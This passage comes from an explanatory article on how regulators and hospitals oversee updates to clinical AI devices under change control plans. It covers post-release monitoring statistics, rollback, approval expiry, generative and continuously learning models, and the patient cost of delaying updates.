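*IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), reports that the forum has finalised a separate document on how regulators can adopt change control plans. The document lists principles for regulators and the main elements of a manufacturer's plan. It covers only software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

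### Monitoring after release

A test before release cannot detect a problem that begins afterwards, such as one caused by a change in a hospital's patients or routines. The IMDRF draft recommends logging a model's inputs, outputs and version number, along with what users did in response. Manufacturers should track performance for relevant groups of patients and for each site, as well as overall. They should also decide in advance what would trigger an investigation. For example, if clinicians often overrule a model whose accuracy appears normal, the manufacturer should find out why.

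The ward team can see some of these signals within a day, such as half the breathing rates going missing or the number of alarms doubling. But to learn how many deteriorations the model missed, the team has to wait for outcomes. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test for cancer, for which researchers wait up to 30 months to see whether a doctor diagnoses the disease. If the manufacturer released a new version every six months, it would release five more before it had complete results for the first.

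The monitoring team will never learn some outcomes. Suppose a hospital follows up 700 of 1,000 patients whom a test has cleared and finds that seven of them, or 1%, have the disease. If the rate among the other 300 is 3%, perhaps because people who felt worse went elsewhere, the true rate among all 1,000 is 1.6%. The team should therefore report how many outcomes are missing and, where possible, trace a random sample of the patients who were not followed up.

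An alarm threshold has to balance false alarms against missed declines in a model's performance, and in a small hospital no threshold reliably avoids both. For example, a hospital might have 100 patient deteriorations a year and a ward model that should catch 80 of them. The count will vary by chance, so the hospital decides to investigate if the model catches 72 or fewer in a year.

| True sensitivity | Chance that the hospital investigates after one year |
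|---|---|
| 80% (no decline) | 3% |
| 75% | 28% |
| 70% | 70% |

The hospital would probably miss a 5-point fall and would have a 30% chance of missing a 10-point fall. Raising the threshold would catch more declines but cause more false alarms. If ten such hospitals pooled their data and kept the same false-alarm rate, they would detect a 5-point fall shared by all ten about 97% of the time. But pooling can hide a local problem. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 60% at one of the ten, the pooled sensitivity would drop by only 2 points.

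Pooling usually depends on the manufacturer, which is legally required to monitor the device but often relies on hospitals for the data, as the IMDRF draft acknowledges. A contract should therefore specify what each hospital records and how soon the manufacturer must report a decline at another site.

There is little evidence that monitoring of this kind is routine. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined public documents for 692 devices and found that only 9% included a prospective study for surveillance after release. The true share could be higher, because some companies may monitor their products without mentioning it in these documents, but a hospital with only the public documents cannot tell which companies do.

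### Rollback and expiry

If monitoring reveals a serious problem, the quickest remedy is often to return to an earlier version. The FDA's list of questions includes whether a manufacturer has criteria or a plan for doing this, and the IMDRF draft stresses version control so that manufacturers can trace a failure and roll back. For the ward model, the hospital would need to keep the old weights together with the matching input code, alarm threshold and staff instructions, because the old weights alone might not work with the new software.

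Rollback helps only if the update caused the problem. If the patients have changed, the old version may do even worse than the new one. The hospital would then have to switch the model off and rely on nurses' ordinary checks. Nurses can get worse at these checks over time, and the IMDRF draft lists the loss of clinical knowledge among the risks of relying on AI. A hospital could have nurses work some shifts without the model to maintain their skills, but patients on those shifts would lose any benefit it provides.

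Neither the FDA's guidance nor the IMDRF draft gives an approved plan an expiry date. Under the draft, manufacturers retiring a product ("sunsetting") should give users a timetable, their reasons and help finding an alternative. But manufacturers choose the retirement date, so a product could stay in use for years based on an old review.

Approval should expire for a good statistical reason. Feng and colleagues found that their policies could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval of updates in between. If the ward model had two releases a year and each was allowed to lose 1 point from the previous version, it could lose 4 points before a two-year review, but 10 before a European certificate reached its five-year limit. The review would also be a chance to choose new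 test data, because records from five years ago may no longer represent current patients.

### Open-ended models and continuous learning

A change control plan works best when the manufacturer can list the changes it expects and the tasks they will affect. This is hard for a device built on a general-purpose language model. The manufacturer may not control the underlying model, and its supplier may change it for reasons unrelated to medicine. The IMDRF draft recommends checking the supplier's version history, update schedule and support commitments beforehand. It also suggests monitoring what users ask, since they may start using the device for untested tasks.

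The number of tasks causes a statistical problem too. Suppose an assistant has 20 important uses, and an update must be shown to be no worse in any of them. If each test has a 90% chance of passing an update that is in fact just as good, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all 20 is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

The manufacturer could run much larger tests or average the scores across uses. An average makes approval easier but can hide worse advice on drug doses. A safer compromise would be to set separate limits for the few uses that could seriously harm a patient, average the rest, and block uses that the plan does not cover.

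Regulators have not settled how to handle these products. In a discussion paper announced on 18 August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to assess the risks of devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). US and UK officials have since discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

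Continuous learning is difficult even for a narrow model. The FDA's 2024 guidance does not rule it out, but the agency suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for automatic updates. If the ward model proposed a new version every night and the hospital allowed 0.2 expected bad approvals a year, each nightly test could have an error rate of at most about 1 in 1,800. A few deteriorations a day would provide far too little data for such a strict test, so even good versions would almost never pass. The hospital would have to let changes accumulate for months before testing them, so the model would in effect have periodic releases.

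If each update isn't tested, approval has to rely more on the boundaries set in advance. A hospital could let the model adjust its alarm threshold within a narrow range that the hospital has already tested from end to end, while the weights stay fixed. This seems a reasonable use of automatic change because the hospital can examine the worst settings in advance, whereas it has no comparable way to examine every set of weights that a model might learn.

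### The cost of delay

Strict approval can also harm patients. Suppose 100 hospitals each have 100 deteriorations a year, and an update would raise the ward model's sensitivity by 5 points. Delaying it for six months would mean

100 × 100 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 250

more missed deteriorations. But an update that lowered sensitivity by 5 points and stayed in use for six months would do just as much damage. Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends largely on how many proposed updates are bad and how reliably the tests identify them.

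Limiting updates can lower a model's performance when most of the updates are good. Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer whose every proposal was 4 points better than the model in use. Average sensitivity over the period was 79% if the manufacturer could release every version at once, 75% with an error budget, and 68% if it could never update. The error budget kept most of the benefit of updating. In practice, nobody knows in advance that every proposal will be an improvement.

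The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) raises the same worry about the FDA's plans for generative AI, warning that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device manufacturers and model developers, which would benefit from faster approval, and the passages that make this point give no estimate of the harm from delay. But the Chamber accepts that rules can be wrong in either direction, and it supports basing the assessment on how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. On that basis, a small change to the wording of a summary that a doctor checks could be approved quickly, while a change to a device that orders treatment by itself would need much stronger evidence.

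Change control plans shorten only the wait for a regulator. They do not shorten a hospital's own silent evaluation or simulated shift, or help with an urgent correction that nobody foresaw. If the ward model began to miss patients on a new drug, and fixing it required adding prescriptions as an input that the plan did not mention, the manufacturer would probably need a new application. Until the FDA had reviewed it, hospitals could warn nurses about patients on the drug or stop using the model for those patients.

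Hospitals that build their own models may be able to correct them faster, because they have direct access to their own records and staff and don't have to wait for a supplier. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan. A hospital that repairs its own model, however, would have only its own patients to test the repair on, and the team that built the model might also decide whether the new version is good enough.
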